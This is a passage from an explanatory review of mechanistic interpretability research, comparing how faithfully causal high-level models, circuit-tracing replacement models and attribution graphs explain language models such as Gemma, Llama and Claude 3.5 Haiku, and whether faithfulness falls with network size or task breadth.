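Li and colleagues addressed this problem in 2026 by training a classifier to recognise the prompts on which a high-level model works. They tested it on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Each prompt listed ten short statements, such as who filled which cup with what, and then asked about one of them. The high-level model has one variable, the position of the relevant statement in the list. Gemma answered more than 98% of the questions correctly, but interchanges worked in both directions for only 24% of prompt pairs.

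The position model worked well for the first three statements and the last, but badly for those in the middle. Its IIA was 90% on new prompts selected using this pattern, and 98% on prompts selected by a classifier based on Gemma's internal features. The position model is therefore accurate on an identifiable part of the task, but Gemma must find the middle statements in some other way.

Li and colleagues had less success with Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for a variable that represents the language spoken in a city and that can change without affecting related facts, such as the city's country. The IIA on new examples was 14.3%. It was about 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking, but this is weak evidence because copying the language between such cities should change nothing.

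The low overall score doesn't prove that Llama has no separate variable for language. Wu and colleagues warn that DAS can miss variables that a network stores in a highly non-linear way. More flexible maps might find such a variable, but they might also produce one that the network doesn't have.

Splitting up the prompts can also help researchers improve a high-level model. For the GPT-2 network that evaluates "(a and b) or c", Li and colleagues started with a high-level model whose only variable was the final answer. Based on the pattern of failures, they added a variable for "a and b". A second round separated a from b, which gave the complete formula, although the researchers still had to choose a task with a simple logical structure.

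### Readable copies of whole networks

The methods described so far start with a guess about one task. Anthropic's researchers instead built a more readable copy of a network so that they could trace what it does on any prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with up to 10 million features. Each feature is an artificial unit that is usually inactive, and many respond to something people can name, such as a city or a rhyme. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The researchers trained the features to reproduce the original MLPs' outputs while keeping as few active as possible, on average 88 per token.

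The copy, called a replacement model, predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Small errors in early layers can grow as later layers build on them.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction for each remaining error:

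original MLP output = output from the features + error term.

They also copy the original network's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. With these additions, the copy reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the copy is faithful. The copy could still respond differently to an intervention than the original network would. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 and the features account for 9, so the error term is 1. If someone suppresses a feature, the error term stays at 1, but the part of the original network it stands for might have changed.

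An attribution graph shows how the active features, the error terms and the words of the prompt affect one another and the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Removing the least influential parts typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, which together explain about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand to make a diagram people can read.

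Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. In one case, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. Suppressing them, or activating features for another word, changed how the line was likely to end. The same intervention on other tokens had no such effect. This supports a small causal model in which Claude chooses a rhyme and then writes towards it. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or the replacement model may have missed the features.

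Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their judgement rather than a measured score, and they published only successful examples.

Some of the failures have clear causes. When someone asked for malware in deliberately garbled text, the relevant part of the graph consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why Claude refused. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that Claude copied the letter B from the right place, but not how it identified B as the correct answer. The method takes attention patterns as given, and this answer depended mainly on them. Lieberum and colleagues had studied the attention heads directly in Chinchilla, which revealed more about this step than the newer method does.

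Ameisen and colleagues score the graphs in two ways. *Completeness* measures how much of the input to the important features comes from other features or the prompt rather than from error terms. The stricter *replacement score* measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt without passing through an error term. One representative graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. When each feature wrote to only one layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37.

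Interventions test the graphs more directly. The graphs' predictions of how suppressing features would affect other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects in the original network. One layer after a change, the copy and the original moved in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The differences grew considerably over later layers.

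Such scores exist for the model with millions of features, but not for the small diagrams that people can understand. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, partly because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that recognise an arithmetic problem. The features can also be too specific to serve as high-level variables. For example, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

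*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports a similar gap in a study that scored circuits for faithfulness. The smaller circuits that people interpreted scored only 0.21.

Other researchers have since built similar tools. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes one that its developers tested on networks with up to 14 billion parameters. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. Both scores are higher than those for the representative Anthropic graph, but the networks and prompts differ.

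On narrow tasks, a replacement model can match the original far more often than Anthropic's 50%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) tested networks with 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on prompts about storing and using memories. The replacement model for the smallest network predicted the same token as the original 98.7% of the time.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) evaluates copies of individual layers separately from the copy of the whole network, and finds that good layer copies do not guarantee a good copy of the network. A replacement model comes closer to covering a whole network than any of the task-specific models, but it still needs many variables to do so.

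### Does faithfulness fall with size or with breadth?

The studies use different scores, so their numbers can't be ranked from best to worst. Ordering them roughly by size still shows which comparisons are possible.

| Study | Network | Breadth | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pîslar and colleagues | GPT-2 small, about 120 million parameters | 64 logic prompts | IIA of 100% on 75% to 88% of prompts |
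| *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* | 0.6 billion | Prompts about memory | Same next token 98.7% of the time |
| Li and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, about 2 billion | Finding one of ten statements | Interchanges worked both ways for 24% of pairs; IIA of 98% on selected prompts |
| Wu and colleagues | Alpaca, 7 billion | One price comparison | IIA of 0.86 to 0.90 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 8 billion | The language of a city, separate from related facts | IIA of 14.3% |
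| Huang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 8 billion | Five tasks with changed prompts | Error-prediction scores of 0.77 to 0.997 in the five cases above |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla, 70 billion | Choosing the letter of a known answer | Most of performance recovered with A to D; a third to half of the loss with random letters |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | Varied text | Same next token on 50% of prompts |
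| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed | Varied individual prompts | Satisfying insight on about a quarter |

IIA was as high as 90% for a price comparison in Alpaca but only 14.3% for the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B, although the two models are almost equally large. Size alone therefore does not explain the difference, which seems to depend on the task and on how cleanly the network separates the variable from related information.

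*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests the effect of size more fairly by using the same task, indirect object identification, in networks from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Its method changes parts of each network that don't matter for the task, which produces variants that should share the same mechanism. It then checks whether a network's representations are more like those of its own variants than like those of another network. A score of 1 means the test doesn't distinguish the two networks.

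The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the GPT-2 and Pythia families, but only 0.13 between them. The method judged Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-160M equivalent, even though the first has more than 17 times as many parameters. Earlier researchers had also found that the Pythia models use the same mechanism for this task, although the larger ones use more components. An explanation of the small network might therefore apply to the large one, but the test doesn't measure how faithful that explanation is for either.

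Replacement models give mixed evidence on whether larger networks are harder to copy faithfully. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, the copy of the 14-billion-parameter network matched its original at least as well as the copies of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter networks did, although the copies used features of different designs. Anthropic's copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku had three times as many features as the copy of the 18-layer model, but its average reconstruction error was higher, at 21.7% compared with 11.5%. A larger or better-trained set of features might close that gap, so it could reflect the resources needed to copy a large network rather than a limit on what a faithful model can capture.

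The evidence about breadth is more consistent, especially within individual studies, where the network and the score stay the same. Chinchilla's program worked less well with unfamiliar letters. Gemma's position variable failed in the middle of the list, and GPT-2's high-level models covered fewer prompts when Pîslar and colleagues required greater accuracy. Alpaca is a partial exception, since its price variables still worked after several changes of wording, but the task was always a single comparison.

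Faithfulness therefore tends to fall as a fixed high-level model has to cover more kinds of input. Whether it also falls as networks grow is still unclear, because the largest networks in the table were tested with different tasks, methods and scores from the small ones. The Pythia results suggest that a mechanism for a narrow task can stay much the same as a network grows, at least up to about 3 billion parameters.
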